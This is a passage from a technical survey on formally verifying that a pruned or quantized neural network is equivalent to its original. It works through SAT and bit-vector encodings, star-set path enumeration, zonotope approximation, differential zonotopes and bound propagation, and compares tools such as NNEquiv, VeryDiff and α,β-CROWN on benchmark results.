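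Narodytska and colleagues give the formula for equivalence but report experiments only on robustness. They used a network with 200 neurons in its first hidden layer and 100 in each of the others. Each query tested whether a small change to one image could change its class, with a limit of 300 seconds. For 200 images of digits and changes of at most one grey level, the plain SAT encoding settled 180 queries, the guided search 171 and an integer program 130. On rotated digits, the guided search settled 197, the plain SAT encoding 179 and the integer program 125.

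The formulas averaged about 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses. An equivalence query would contain a second network and might cover a much larger region than the neighbourhood of one image, so equivalence queries are probably harder to solve than these robustness queries.

### Quantized networks as bit vectors

Most quantized networks use more than one bit per number. An SMT solver can represent each number as a bit vector, a fixed-length string of bits, and reproduce the hardware's arithmetic. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) uses a bit-vector logic in which satisfiability is NP-complete.

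*Neural Model Checking* (2024) gives a practical encoding. It multiplies every weight and bias by 2^f, where f is the number of fractional bits, and drops the remaining decimals. The bit vectors must be long enough that no intermediate result overflows. Negative numbers slowed down the solver, so the encoding separates them and subtracts them in a single step. It also replaces multiplication by a fixed weight with shifts and additions. For instance, five times a number is the number shifted left two places plus the number itself.

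T_1's weights are all 1 or −1, so three fractional bits store them exactly. The constant second score, 0.8, is multiplied by 8 to give 6.4 and stored as 6, which represents 0.75. If the inputs are also multiples of 1/8, the region contains 17 of them. R chooses the first class from x = 0.875 upwards. The quantized network makes the same choice as R on every input except possibly x = 0.75, where both of its scores are 6. If ties go to the first class, this input is a counterexample. If they go to the second, the networks agree on all 17 inputs.

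Frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow have their own rules for rounding and for clipping numbers that are too large. A proof that assumes simpler rounding rules may not apply to the deployed network, because a single different rounding can change the predicted class of an input near a decision boundary. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2023) claims to be the first formal approach to capture the quantization scheme of these two frameworks precisely. It starts from integer linear programming rather than bit vectors, and reports handling networks more than twice as large as earlier approaches could.

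#### Choosing bit widths with CEG4N

CEG4N, a tool by Matos and colleagues, alternates between a genetic algorithm and a verifier to search for the quantization with the smallest total number of bits, allowing 2 to 52 per layer. It writes the original network and each proposed quantized network as C programs and passes them to ESBMC, an SMT-based verifier for C. ESBMC checks top-1 equivalence in a box around one sample input from each class.

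For five collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, CEG4N found widths of 5 to 14 bits per layer within minutes. For two digit classifiers with at most 35 ReLUs, it took hours, finishing when at most ten of the 784 pixels could vary and timing out when all of them could.

Every completed run ended after one iteration because the verifier accepted the first proposal, so the experiments never used the feedback from counterexamples. The verified boxes also cover little of the input space. CEG4N proved a quantized iris classifier equivalent to the original around three sample inputs, but accuracy still fell from 93.33 to 83.33 percent because the two networks disagreed on some inputs outside the boxes.

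The proofs also do not cover the rounding of activations on a device that computes with integers. Both C programs compute in double precision and differ only in their weights and biases, so the proofs cover only the effect of rounding the parameters. Matos and colleagues leave networks that run entirely on integer arithmetic to future work.

*Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) applied ESBMC to quantized graph neural networks, which take graphs as input, and also reported limited scalability.

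A solver can reduce the work of checking a property on T by reusing what it learned when checking the original network, R. *MUC-G4* does this with minimal unsatisfiable cores, which are sets of constraints that cannot all hold together but can if any one is removed. After quantization, the formulas for R and T have matching variables. After pruning, an indicator in the formula marks the deleted neurons. The cores from R then guide the search on T. If R violated the property, *MUC-G4* first looks for a counterexample for T along the same path. However, it only rechecks a property of a single network, so R and T may give different outputs even if both satisfy it.

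## Deciding equivalence by enumerating activation patterns

Geometric path enumeration propagates the whole input region through a network as a set and splits it wherever a neuron changes state. It builds the cells one at a time and, in exact arithmetic, never explores an activation pattern that no input produces. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues developed it for single networks in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), and Teuber and colleagues extended it to pairs in 2021.

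### Sending a set through one network

The method stores each set as a star set. This consists of a centre c, a matrix G whose columns are the generators, and a polytope P, known as the predicate. Together they describe the set

{c + Gα : α in P}.

For the input region, c is the zero vector, G is the identity matrix and P is the region itself, so α is the input x. Later layers change c and G, but α still denotes the original input.

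An affine layer with weight matrix W and bias b turns c into Wc + b and G into WG, and leaves P unchanged. This step is exact and takes only matrix multiplication. Storing the set as a plain list of inequalities would be worse, because no efficient way is known to apply general affine maps to such a list in high dimensions, as Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020) explain in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*.

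ReLU acts on one coordinate at a time. On the set, coordinate n has the value c_n + G_n α, where G_n is row n of G. Two linear programs over P find its smallest and largest values, and there are three cases:

- If the coordinate is never negative, nothing changes.
- If it is never positive, c_n and G_n become zero.
- If it takes both signs, the set splits in two. One part adds c_n + G_n α ≥ 0 to its predicate. The other adds c_n + G_n α ≤ 0 and sets c_n and G_n to zero.

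The new constraints are linear in α, so each predicate still defines a polytope. Tran and colleagues illustrate the split with a square whose coordinates both run from −1 to 1. Applying ReLU to the first coordinate keeps the right half of the square and flattens the left half onto a vertical line segment. The segment's predicate still describes the entire left half, so it identifies the inputs that were mapped to the segment.

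For the running network R, the set starts as c = 0, G = 1 and 0 ≤ α ≤ 2. The first layer produces the coordinates α and α − 1. Only α − 1 takes both signs, so there is one cut, at α = 1:

| Predicate | Hidden layer after ReLU | Output of R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 | (α, 0) | (α, 0.8) |
| 1 ≤ α ≤ 2 | (α, α − 1) | (1, 0.8) |

Each set that reaches the output belongs to one activation pattern. Its predicate contains the inputs with that pattern, and c and G give the affine map that the network computes on them. If the property concerns only one network, the verifier adds the conditions for a violation to each predicate. The predicates that are still nonempty describe all the counterexamples.

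For one query about a 300-neuron collision-avoidance network, Bak and colleagues counted 338,600 output sets, far fewer than the 2^300 conceivable activation patterns. Even so, *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) describes exact star sets as often infeasible for very large networks or high-dimensional inputs.

#### Avoiding linear programs

Solving two linear programs for every neuron in every set is slow. Zonotopes make many of them unnecessary. A zonotope has the same form as a star set, but its predicate is a box, which makes it easy to find the largest value of

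c_n + g_1 α_1 + … + g_p α_p.

Each α_i takes its upper limit if g_i is positive and its lower limit if g_i is negative. If every α_i runs from −1 to 1, the maximum is c_n + |g_1| + … + |g_p|.

A zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so it can't represent most of the shapes that cuts produce, such as a triangle. Bak and colleagues therefore keep a zonotope alongside each star set and apply the same affine maps to both, but do not cut the zonotope. The zonotope always contains the star set, so if the zonotope's bounds fix a neuron's sign, the neuron needs no linear program. For the remaining neurons, they also track one point in the star set. If a neuron is positive at that point, one linear program is enough to check whether it can be negative elsewhere in the set.

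After a cut, the verifier can shrink the box around the part that is left. In the running example, cutting at α = 1 shrinks the interval from [0, 2] to [0, 1], which fits the remaining part exactly. But with two inputs between 0 and 1, the constraint α_1 + α_2 ≤ 1 removes half of the square, and the smallest box around the remaining triangle is still the whole square.

Bak and colleagues tested these changes on 180 single-network collision-avoidance queries, with a ten-minute limit for each. Processing all sets one layer at a time settled about 90 queries. Following one set to the output before returning to the others settled about 120, mainly because it reached counterexamples sooner. Adding zonotopes and tracked points raised the number to about 145, and the full version, running on 12 threads, settled all 180. The query with 338,600 sets took 88 seconds, compared with 12,576 seconds in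 the original implementation, which explored the same number of sets.

### Extending the method to two networks

If a verifier sent the region through R and T separately, it would get two lists of output sets and would still have to work out which outputs belong to the same input. Teuber and colleagues avoid this by sending each set through R first and then through T:

1. Put the input region ⟨c, G, P⟩ on a list of sets to process, starting in R.
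2. Take a set from the list and pass it through one neuron of its current network, splitting it if necessary. Put the results back on the list.
3. When a set leaves R as ⟨c_R, G_R, P_R⟩, store c_R and G_R. Then start again at the input with ⟨c, G, P_R⟩, the part of the region that led to this output, and send it through T.
4. When the set leaves T as ⟨c_T, G_T, P_T⟩, check the property for the two outputs c_R + G_R α and c_T + G_T α over all α in P_T. If it fails, report that the networks are not equivalent.
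5. If the list is empty and every check has succeeded, report that they are equivalent.

The correspondence theorem guarantees that the pairs of outputs in step 4 are the right ones:

{(R(x), T(x)) : x in ⟨c, G, P_T⟩} = {(c_R + G_R α, c_T + G_T α) : α in P_T}.

It follows from two properties of exact propagation. Once a set has passed through R, R(c + Gα) = c_R + G_R α for every α in P_R, and a corresponding formula holds for T on P_T. Since T's cuts can only shrink the set, P_T lies inside P_R, so both formulas hold on P_T. The check must use P_T for both networks, because T's formula may be wrong on the rest of P_R.

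The predicates also cover the whole region. Those that leave R together make up P, and those that leave T together make up the P_R they started from. Every input in the region therefore belongs to at least one final set, or leaf, so if all leaves pass the check, the property holds for the whole region.

A product network would give the same pairs of outputs, but its larger matrices take longer to process. If R and T both have layers of 50 neurons, each weight matrix between layers has 2,500 entries in either network and 10,000 in the product network, where half the entries are zeros because neurons of R and T aren't connected to each other. Padding the shallower network would add more work, and Teuber and colleagues warn that this could cancel the benefit of a small T.

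#### The two leaves of the running pair

R has already produced two sets. In T_0.9, the hidden neuron has the pre-activation 1 − α. It is never negative for 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 and never positive for 1 ≤ α ≤ 2, so T_0.9 needs no cuts of its own. The two sets become two leaves:

| Leaf | R | T_0.9 | First output of R − T_0.9 | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 | (α, 0.8) | (0.1 + 0.9α, 0.8) | −0.1 + 0.1α | 0.1, at α = 0 |
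| 1 ≤ α ≤ 2 | (1, 0.8) | (1, 0.8) | 0 | 0 |

Without the shared α, the output ranges on the first leaf would only show that the difference lies between −1 and 0.9.

### Checking a leaf

For epsilon-equivalence in the L-infinity norm, the verifier subtracts the two stars to get

⟨c_R − c_T, G_R − G_T, P_T⟩

and looks for the largest absolute value of each coordinate. It first replaces P_T with the box around it, which gives a quick upper bound. If this bound is not below ε, it solves the linear programs over P_T itself. Suppose a leaf has two inputs that satisfy α_1 + α_2 ≤ 1 within the unit square, and the outputs differ by 0.1α_1 + 0.1α_2. The box bound is 0.2, which is not enough to prove equivalence for ε = 0.15. The linear program takes the extra constraint into account and finds the true maximum of 0.1. For exact equivalence, comparing coefficients replaces these programs.

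For top-1 equivalence, the verifier uses the same check as the proof that the problem is in coNP. For each class j, it restricts the leaf to the inputs where R chooses j and maximizes T_k − T_j for every other class k, where T_k is T's score for class k. The leaf passes if no maximum is positive. With O outputs, this takes O × (O − 1) linear programs per leaf, whereas epsilon-equivalence takes at most 2O. Teuber and colleagues also mention passing the leaf to a mixed-integer solver instead, using the selector encoding by Kleine Büning and colleagues.

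For R and T_0.9, the programs give these results:

| Leaf | R's class | Part of the leaf | Quantity to maximize | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 | first | 0.8 ≤ α ≤ 1 | 0.8 − (0.1 + 0.9α) | −0.02, at α = 0.8 |
| 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 | second | 0 ≤ α ≤ 0.8 | (0.1 + 0.9α) − 0.8 | 0.02, at α = 0.8 |
| 1 ≤ α ≤ 2 | first | 1 ≤ α ≤ 2 | 0.8 − 1 | −0.2, everywhere |
| 1 ≤ α ≤ 2 | second | empty | | |

The maximum of 0.02 shows that the networks are not top-1 equivalent. But the solver returns x = 0.8, where R's scores tie, so this input may not be a counterexample. The violation changes continuously with x, so a slightly smaller x gives a counterexample under any tie rule. At x = 0.79, for example, the violation is still 0.011.

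The leaf also contains the full set of disagreements. In the part where R chooses the second class, the condition 0.1 + 0.9α ≥ 0.8 holds for 7/9 ≤ α ≤ 0.8, the same interval that logical search found earlier. Teuber and colleagues suggest that extracting such polytopes could provide many counterexamples at once for retraining T.

### Almost identical neurons

Exact enumeration gets harder when T's neurons are slightly shifted copies of R's. Suppose rounding changes the bias of T_0.9's hidden neuron from 1 to 1.001, so that its first output is 1 − 0.9 · ReLU(1.001 − x). R still changes state at x = 1, but T now changes state at x = 1.001. The set from 1 to 2 therefore needs another cut, which creates a third leaf only 0.001 wide:

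| Leaf | First output of T − R | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 0.0991 − 0.1x | 0.0991 |
| 1 ≤ x ≤ 1.001 | −0.9 · (1.001 − x) | 0.0009 |
| 1.001 ≤ x ≤ 2 | 0 | 0 |

The narrow leaf has almost no effect on the result, but the verifier must process it like any other, and linear-programming solvers can run into numerical problems with such small sets.

The number of these slivers can grow quickly. If R's first layer has n unstable neurons and there are at least n inputs, these neurons can divide the region into 2^n cells. If each neuron has a slightly shifted copy in T, the neuron and its copy can be both on, both off, or in a third state where only one is on, so there can be 3^n cells. For n = 10, that is 59,049 cells instead of 1,024. Rounding a network's weights typically produces such pairs, and for that case Teuber and colleagues recommend a different method that tracks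 weight differences directly.

### Approximating before cutting

Many cuts are unnecessary for proving the property, so a verifier can first approximate the unstable neurons and cut only where the resulting bounds are too loose.

Teuber and colleagues approximate with zonotopes. For an unstable neuron with pre-activation z between l and u, the output y = ReLU(z) always satisfies

λz ≤ y ≤ λ(z − l), with λ = u / (u − l).

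These two lines, together with the limits on z, form a parallelogram around the graph of ReLU. The zonotope represents it with a new variable β between −1 and 1:

y = λz − (λl/2) · (1 + β).

The parallelogram has twice the area of the triangle that a mixed-integer solver uses in its relaxation, so it gives looser bounds. However, it keeps the set a zonotope, which the verifier can bound without a linear program. Tran and colleagues use the triangle in their approximate method, which adds one variable and three constraints to the star set for each unstable neuron.

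In the running example, both unstable neurons have l = −1 and u = 1, so λ = 1/2. With the variables β for R and γ for T_0.9, the approximations are

ReLU(x − 1) ≈ (x − 1)/2 + (1 + β)/4

ReLU(1 − x) ≈ (1 − x)/2 + (1 + γ)/4,

and T_0.9 exceeds R by

0.075 − 0.05x + 0.25β − 0.225γ.

Over the whole region, this lies between −0.5 and 0.55, so a single check proves equivalence for ε = 0.6 without any cuts. The bound is too loose for ε = 0.2, but after a cut at x = 1, both neurons are stable on each side and the bounds shrink to the exact deviations of 0.1 and 0.

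#### Ghost splits

The approximation errors accumulate from layer to layer and can make stable neurons look unstable. Teuber and colleagues call the unnecessary cuts at such neurons ghost splits. For example, suppose a second-layer neuron had the pre-activation

1.2 + ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x).

This equals x + 0.2 for every x, so the neuron is on throughout the region. With the approximations above, its pre-activation becomes x + 0.2 + (β − γ)/4, which ranges from −0.3 to 2.7. The neuron therefore looks unstable, although a cut at x = 1 in the first layer would have shown that it is stable.

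A verifier that splits on this neuron creates an "off" branch that no real input can reach. It may be unable to detect this, because the condition for the branch,

x + 0.2 + (β − γ)/4 ≤ 0,

has solutions when β and γ can vary freely. The approximation variables also make the linear programs larger. To keep them small, Teuber and colleagues replace the part of a constraint that contains these variables with its smallest possible value. Here (β − γ)/4 is at least −0.5, so the constraint becomes x ≤ 0.3. This is safe because it never removes a real input, but the verifier now has to process an imaginary branch over the interval from 0 to 0.3.

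Ghost splits are hard to tell apart from real ones. Only the first candidate the verifier encounters is certain to be real, since no approximation precedes it. The simplest refinement strategy therefore splits at that neuron, approximates all later ones again, and repeats until it proves the property on every branch.

### When refinement saves time

The cuts form a binary tree, in which each inner node is a cut and each leaf is a final set. Teuber and colleagues use this tree to compare exact enumeration with refinement. Let K be the number of leaves in the exact tree. A binary tree with K leaves has 2K − 2 edges. If checking the property takes time t_c and moving a set along an edge takes time t_d, exact enumeration takes about

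K · (t_c + 2t_d).

Refinement can stop earlier on many branches, which gives a smaller tree with K* leaves. But it also checks the property at every inner node, so its running time is at least about

K* · (2t_c + 2t_d),

even if the approximations themselves take no time. Refinement can therefore save time only if

K / K* > (2t_c + 2t_d) / (t_c + 2t_d).

The right side lies between 1 and 2. If checks and moves take equally long, it is 4/3, so refinement has to avoid more than a quarter of the leaves. If checks take nearly all the time, refinement has to avoid about half the leaves. Top-1 equivalence is closer to this second case than epsilon-equivalence is, because its checks require many more linear programs.

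Both outcomes occur in the running example. For ε = 0.6, refinement needs one check and exact enumeration needs two. For ε = 0.2, refinement needs three checks, because it first checks the whole region without success and then checks the same two leaves as exact enumeration. Earlier work on single networks also found refinement to be sometimes slower than exact enumeration, and Teuber and colleagues saw the same on some of their network pairs.

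An ideal strategy would make exactly the cuts each branch needs and check the property once at the end of each branch, which would take about K* · (t_c + 2t_d). In practice, the number of cuts isn't known in advance and has to be guessed. Teuber and colleagues noticed that stretches of branches that needed many cuts alternated with stretches that needed few. One of their heuristics therefore starts with one cut fewer than the previous branch needed. Another uses the largest number of cuts that any earlier branch needed.

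They compared the strategies on nine pairs of networks that were equivalent on the chosen regions. Four pairs came from collision avoidance and five from classifying digits of 8 × 8 pixels. The total running times were:

| Strategy | Total time |
|---|---|
| Exact enumeration, with zonotopes to avoid linear programs | 54,390 s |
| Approximate, then cut at the first candidate | 2,489 s |
| The same, with smaller, approximate linear programs | 1,631 s |
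| Cut as often as the most demanding earlier branch | 19,191 s |
| Cut once less than the previous branch | 1,553 s |
| Ideal number of cuts, known in advance | 635 s |

Approximation made the largest difference, reducing the total time by a factor of almost 22. A poor guess about the depth lost most of this gain, probably because one branch that needed many cuts caused unnecessary cuts on all the later ones. The best heuristic took only 5 percent less time than always starting without cuts. The ideal strategy relies on depths from an earlier run, so it is not a usable algorithm, but its total suggests that a better heuristic could still more than halve the time.

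The overall 35-fold speed-up probably overstates the benefit for other networks, because Teuber and colleagues chose each region to be difficult for exact enumeration. The totals also depend heavily on the pair with the largest digit classifier, which took 707 of the 1,553 seconds with the best heuristic. The collision-avoidance results support sending sets through R and T in turn, since a smaller T reduced the time. The two pairs with small students took 85 and 109 seconds, and the two with retrained networks of the original size took 167 and 327.

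### Tracking the difference layer by layer

Approximating R and T separately makes their errors add up even if the networks are identical. For example, if the running network R is compared with a copy of itself, ReLU(x − 1) contributes an error of β/4 in one network and γ/4 in the other. The resulting bound on the difference is 0.5, although the true difference is 0.

In 2024, Teuber and colleagues addressed this with differential zonotopes, which build on the earlier work of Paulsen and colleagues. Besides a zonotope for each network, the method carries a third one for the difference between them. Let h_R and h_T be the values that enter a layer, and let D = h_R − h_T. At the input, D is 0, because both networks receive the same x. After an affine layer, the difference is

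W_R D + (W_R − W_T) h_T + (b_R − b_T).

R's weights thus multiply the old difference, and the change in weights and biases adds a new part. At a ReLU, each neuron of the pair can be on, off or unstable, and six of the nine combinations need no additional error term for the difference. If both neurons are unstable, the method takes the new difference to lie between 0 and the old one, because ReLU never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign.

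For two identical networks, every term stays at 0, which proves exact equivalence without any cuts. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) works through such a case for a small network with two inputs. Differential zonotopes also handle slightly shifted neurons easily. The pre-activations 1 − x and 1.001 − x differ by −0.001, so after ReLU their difference lies between −0.001 and 0, whereas exact enumeration would have to create a sliver for this pair. On one family of digit classifiers, adding differential zonotopes let an otherwise unchanged tool prove epsilon-equivalence for 1,430 percent more queries.

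The method works best when each neuron in T resembles its counterpart in R. The only hidden neuron in T_0.9 computes ReLU(1 − x), which resembles none of R's neurons. Matching it with any of them gives a differential bound above 1 on the first output, which is looser than the 0.55 from subtracting the separate zonotopes.

Differential zonotopes also do not help with top-1 equivalence, and they slowed its verification in the tests by Teuber and colleagues. A bound on the difference between the two networks' outputs guarantees that they choose the same class only where R has a large enough margin, but top-1 equivalence also covers inputs where the margin is almost 0. Delta-top-1 equivalence leaves those inputs out, so differential zonotopes can help to prove it.

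VeryDiff, the tool that implements the method, refines its bounds by halving the input region along one coordinate, rather than splitting it where a neuron changes state. The boundaries between halves may not match those of the cells, so neurons can remain unstable after many splits. As a result, VeryDiff is not guaranteed to decide every query, unlike exact path enumeration, although it is sound.

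## Choosing an input region and a method

A proof of equivalence covers only the inputs in its region, so an engineer should choose the region before the method. Published tests use small balls around data points, sets of freely varying pixels, clusters of training data and whole operating ranges.

### What a proof on each region is worth

A ball in the L-infinity norm is a box containing every input whose coordinates each differ from those of a data point by at most a given radius. Teuber and colleagues used radii of 3 to 6 around 100 images of handwritten digits, where grey levels usually run from 0 to 255. A proof on one of these balls guarantees that the networks stay equivalent when noise of that size is added to the image, but it doesn't cover another person's handwriting. With 784 pixels per image, 100 balls of radius 6 fill less than one part in 10^1000 of the space of possible images.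 Most of that space is noise that nobody needs to classify, but nearly all the images a deployed network will receive also lie outside the balls.

The running example has the same problem on a small scale. With data points at 0.2, 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8 and a radius of 0.15, R and T_0.9 choose the same class on all four balls, which cover 60 percent of the region. But they disagree between 7/9 and 0.8, in a gap between two balls. Teuber and colleagues cite an earlier objection that balls around data points are not necessarily a meaningful specification.

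A pixel perturbation lets a few chosen pixels take any value (15 to 24 pixels in the digit tests) and fixes the rest. A proof on such a region covers any smudge or sensor fault that affects only those pixels. It doesn't carry over to other pixels, and there are more than 10^31 ways to choose 15 pixels out of 784. The region has few dimensions, which helps the verifier. For example, VeryDiff drops the fixed inputs from its zonotopes.

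Kleine Büning and colleagues derive their regions from clusters of training data. Their method starts with as many clusters as there are labels, then divides any cluster with mixed labels until every cluster has a single label. Each cluster's centre and radius define a region. They argue that differences near the training data matter more than differences where nobody would use the networks, and that a restricted region allows tighter bounds. A proof on a cluster region also covers the inputs between training examples, which a set of small balls would miss. An engineer can estimate the practical coverage of such proofs by counting how many inputs from a separate test set fall inside the proved regions.

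For a network with few inputs, the region can be its whole operating range, such as the full range of each sensor. A proof over this region is the most useful kind because it doesn't depend on a sample of data. The deployed system can also check whether the proof applies, with two comparisons per input, and use R when it doesn't. But the region is a box, which includes combinations of values that never occur together, so a counterexample may be irrelevant. Extra linear inequalities can exclude such combinations if they are known.

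Large regions are currently practical only for small networks. Teuber and colleagues tested regions of up to three standard deviations around the mean input on particle-jet classifiers with 40 to 160 ReLUs. They note that earlier work on properties of a whole input space was limited to networks with at most 50 ReLUs.

#### Top-1 equivalence needs regions without a boundary

Top-1 equivalence fails if R's decision boundary moves anywhere in the region, as it does between R and T_0.9. Pruning usually moves the boundary, and a large region nearly always contains part of it.

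If none of R's decision boundary lies in the input region, R predicts one class k for every input there. Top-1 equivalence then means that T also predicts k throughout the region, so two queries, each involving only one network's neurons, can replace the query about the pair. The first checks whether R always predicts k, and the second checks the same for T. If R does not always predict k, the region contains part of its decision boundary, and a pruned T will probably disagree with R somewhere near that boundary.

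Most small regions around data points contain no decision boundary. On 1,199 ball and pixel queries about pruned digit classifiers, a version of VeryDiff that bounded each network separately proved top-1 equivalence for 895. On a similar set of 701 queries, the same version proved epsilon-equivalence with ε = 1 for only 23. This is probably because R's highest score leads by a wide margin on most of these regions, so even loose bounds are enough to determine the class.

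### Path enumeration against mixed-integer programming

In 2021, Teuber and colleagues compared NNEquiv, their path-enumeration tool, with the mixed-integer tool by Kleine Büning and colleagues, which they call MILPEquiv. They ran both on nine pairs of networks that were equivalent on the chosen regions, with one thread and a limit of three hours:

| Pair | Property | NNEquiv | MILPEquiv |
|---|---|---|---|
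| Collision avoidance 1, retrained | ε = 0.05 | 167 s | timeout |
| Collision avoidance 1, student | ε = 0.05 | 85 s | timeout |
| Collision avoidance 2, retrained | ε = 0.05 | 327 s | timeout |
| Collision avoidance 2, student | ε = 0.05 | 109 s | 320 s |
| Digits, large | ε = 15 | 36 s | 20 s |
| Digits, small | top-1 | 14 s | 4 s |
| Digits, medium | top-1 | 95 s | 4 s |
| Digits, large | top-1 | 13 s | 26 s |
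| Digits, larger | top-1 | 707 s | 386 s |

NNEquiv was faster on all four collision-avoidance pairs, and MILPEquiv was faster on four of the five digit pairs. The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs and the digit networks have 64. Teuber and colleagues found that NNEquiv's linear programs took about ten times as long for the digit networks. They suspect the number of inputs is the cause, because the number of constraints did not explain the difference.

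Teuber and colleagues chose these regions to be hard for exact path enumeration. Such regions are not necessarily hard for a mixed-integer solver, so the times and the ranking could differ on regions chosen for another reason.

On the 900 boxes around known disagreements, with a two-minute limit per box, NNEquiv found 890 counterexamples, compared with 305 for MILPEquiv and 315 for MILPEquiv without neuron bounds. Successful runs averaged 2.7 seconds for NNEquiv, 14.9 for MILPEquiv and 7.2 for MILPEquiv without the bounds. Because the centre of every box was a counterexample, the test measures how quickly each tool reaches its first concrete input, not how well it finds rare disagreements.

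#### The effect of a smaller tolerance

Proofs take longer as ε shrinks, because the verifier has to refine more of its approximations. Teuber and colleagues varied ε from 500 down to 0.005 on the collision-avoidance pairs and saw this in every tool they tried. MILPEquiv timed out on three of the four pairs when ε was 0.05 or less. One of the students was not equivalent to its original at ε = 0.005.

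ReluDiff tracks weight differences and needs two networks of the same structure. Its speed depended just as much on how similar the weights were. It quickly verified networks with truncated weights, where the mean absolute difference between weights was about 0.00009. On the retrained networks, where the mean difference was about 0.48, it was slower than NNEquiv for every ε up to 5 and ran out of time for the smallest values.

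### Bound propagation with branch and bound

Neither tool in the 2021 comparison represents the fastest general-purpose verifiers. α,β-CROWN, which Teuber and colleagues name as the fastest verifier at the 2024 verification competition, uses bound propagation and needs a product network to check equivalence.

Bound propagation encloses each unstable ReLU between a straight line above it and another below. It carries these lines through the layers until it has a linear function of the input that the output cannot exceed. Setting each input to its upper or lower limit, depending on the sign of its coefficient, maximizes a linear function over a box, so this step needs no solver. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, which suits graphics processors.

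In the product network of R and T_0.9, write p for ReLU(x − 1) and q for ReLU(1 − x). The first output of R exceeds that of T_0.9 by

x − 1 − p + 0.9q.

An upper bound needs a line below p and a line above q. On the region from 0 to 2,

p ≥ α(x − 1) for any α from 0 to 1, and q ≤ 1 − x/2.

Substituting both lines gives

R − T_0.9 ≤ (0.55 − α)x + α − 0.1.

This is α − 0.1 at x = 0 and 1 − α at x = 2. The bound is the larger of these two values, so it is 1 when α = 0 and 0.9 when α = 1. It is lowest at α = 0.55, where both values are 0.45, which is the same bound that the relaxed mixed-integer program gives. The "α" in the tool's name refers to these slopes, which the tool adjusts in small steps to tighten the bound.

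If the bound is still too loose, the tool splits on a neuron. Suppose R's unstable neuron is off, so p = 0. The bound becomes 0.55x − 0.1, which reaches 1 at x = 2. But x = 2 does not belong to this branch, because the neuron is off only for x ≤ 1. To use this fact without a linear program, the tool adds a multiple of the condition. In the branch, β(1 − x) is never negative for any β ≥ 0, so

R − T_0.9 ≤ 0.55x − 0.1 + β(1 − x)

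is still a valid bound there. With β = 0.55, it is 0.45 for every x. If T's neuron is on as well, q = 1 − x, and the bound becomes 0.1x − 0.1 + β(1 − x). Setting β = 0.1 reduces it to 0, the exact maximum on this cell.

Once the search has fixed every unstable neuron, the best multipliers give the exact maximum on the cell, by linear programming duality. The method is therefore complete. In practice, the tool tries to prove the property long before it reaches single cells.

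On a product network, the errors from R's lines and T's lines add up, as they do with separate zonotopes. According to Teuber and colleagues, early work on equivalence rejected product networks for this reason, and Habeeb and Prabhakar challenged that view in 2024 with an approach built on α,β-CROWN.

### Five tools on the same queries

In a 2024 paper that appeared at a conference in 2025, Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NNEquiv and MILPEquiv. They limited each query to two minutes on one thread of a desktop processor.

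The 306 collision-avoidance queries used ε = 0.05 and covered 45 networks with 5 to 30 percent of their neurons pruned. The 701 digit queries used ε = 1 and covered a classifier with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs, with 5 percent of the ReLUs pruned. Before the test, Teuber and colleagues dropped all queries in which the centre of the region was already a counterexample.

| Tool | Collision avoidance: proofs | Collision avoidance: counterexamples | Digits: proofs | Digits: counterexamples |
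|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |
| MILPEquiv | 16 | 3 | – | – |

VeryDiff settled all but three of the collision-avoidance queries, but at most 414 of the 701 digit queries. MILPEquiv timed out so often on the digit queries that Teuber and colleagues stopped after 400, when it had produced seven proofs and 28 counterexamples. On collision-avoidance queries that VeryDiff and the compared tool both solved, VeryDiff's median speed-up was 15 times over α,β-CROWN, 37 times over NNEquiv, 141 times over Marabou and more than 7,000 times over MILPEquiv.

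These results come from VeryDiff's own developers, and the set-up probably put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage. Teuber and colleagues adapted its recommended settings to a single processor thread, which removes most of the benefit of its matrix operations. For the digits, it also spent 80 percent of its time refining neuron bounds, so they warn that the speed-ups there may be exaggerated, though they consider the numbers of solved queries accurate.

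The tools are good at different things. α,β-CROWN found 48 more counterexamples than VeryDiff on the digits, which Teuber and colleagues attribute to the attacks it runs before attempting a proof. VeryDiff only tries the centre of each box and the candidate worst cases it gets from its zonotopes. If both tools are correct, no query can have both a proof and a counterexample, so running both would settle at least 462 of the 701 queries.

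NeuroDiff checks only one output, so it needed a separate comparison with VeryDiff. On 338 single-output collision-avoidance queries, VeryDiff produced 169 proofs and 161 counterexamples, while NeuroDiff produced 121 proofs and 79 counterexamples. On 1,089 digit queries, the proof counts were closer, at 457 for VeryDiff and 410 for NeuroDiff, but VeryDiff found 242 counterexamples and NeuroDiff found 48.

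#### When tracking the difference helps

To test the effect of tracking the difference, Teuber and colleagues also ran VeryDiff without it, computing the difference from the separate zonotopes at the end. For collision avoidance, this version proved 149 queries instead of 150 and was usually slightly faster. VeryDiff's lead over the other tools on those networks must therefore come from something else, such as its fast zonotopes and how it splits the input region. For the digits, tracking the difference raised the number of proofs from 23 to 352. A verifier can split a region with only five inputs until even loose bounds suffice, but with hundreds of inputs it needs good bounds from the start.

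In tests on small rice classifiers, tracking brought the largest gains when the absolute weight differences between the networks added up to less than 100. When the sum was below 20, the median speed-up exceeded 100 times. Heavier pruning, longer retraining and changes in more layers all increase this sum. The gains were also smaller when the networks had four hidden layers instead of two, partly because approximation errors accumulate from layer to layer. Teuber and colleagues suggest making networks wider rather than deeper if someone plans to verify their equivalence later.

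Quantized networks are probably better candidates than pruned ones. *MUC-G4* found that the logical conflicts recorded while verifying an original network usually remained valid after quantization, which suggests that most neurons kept their states. Pruning disturbed the similarity between neurons more and made the later search require more computation.

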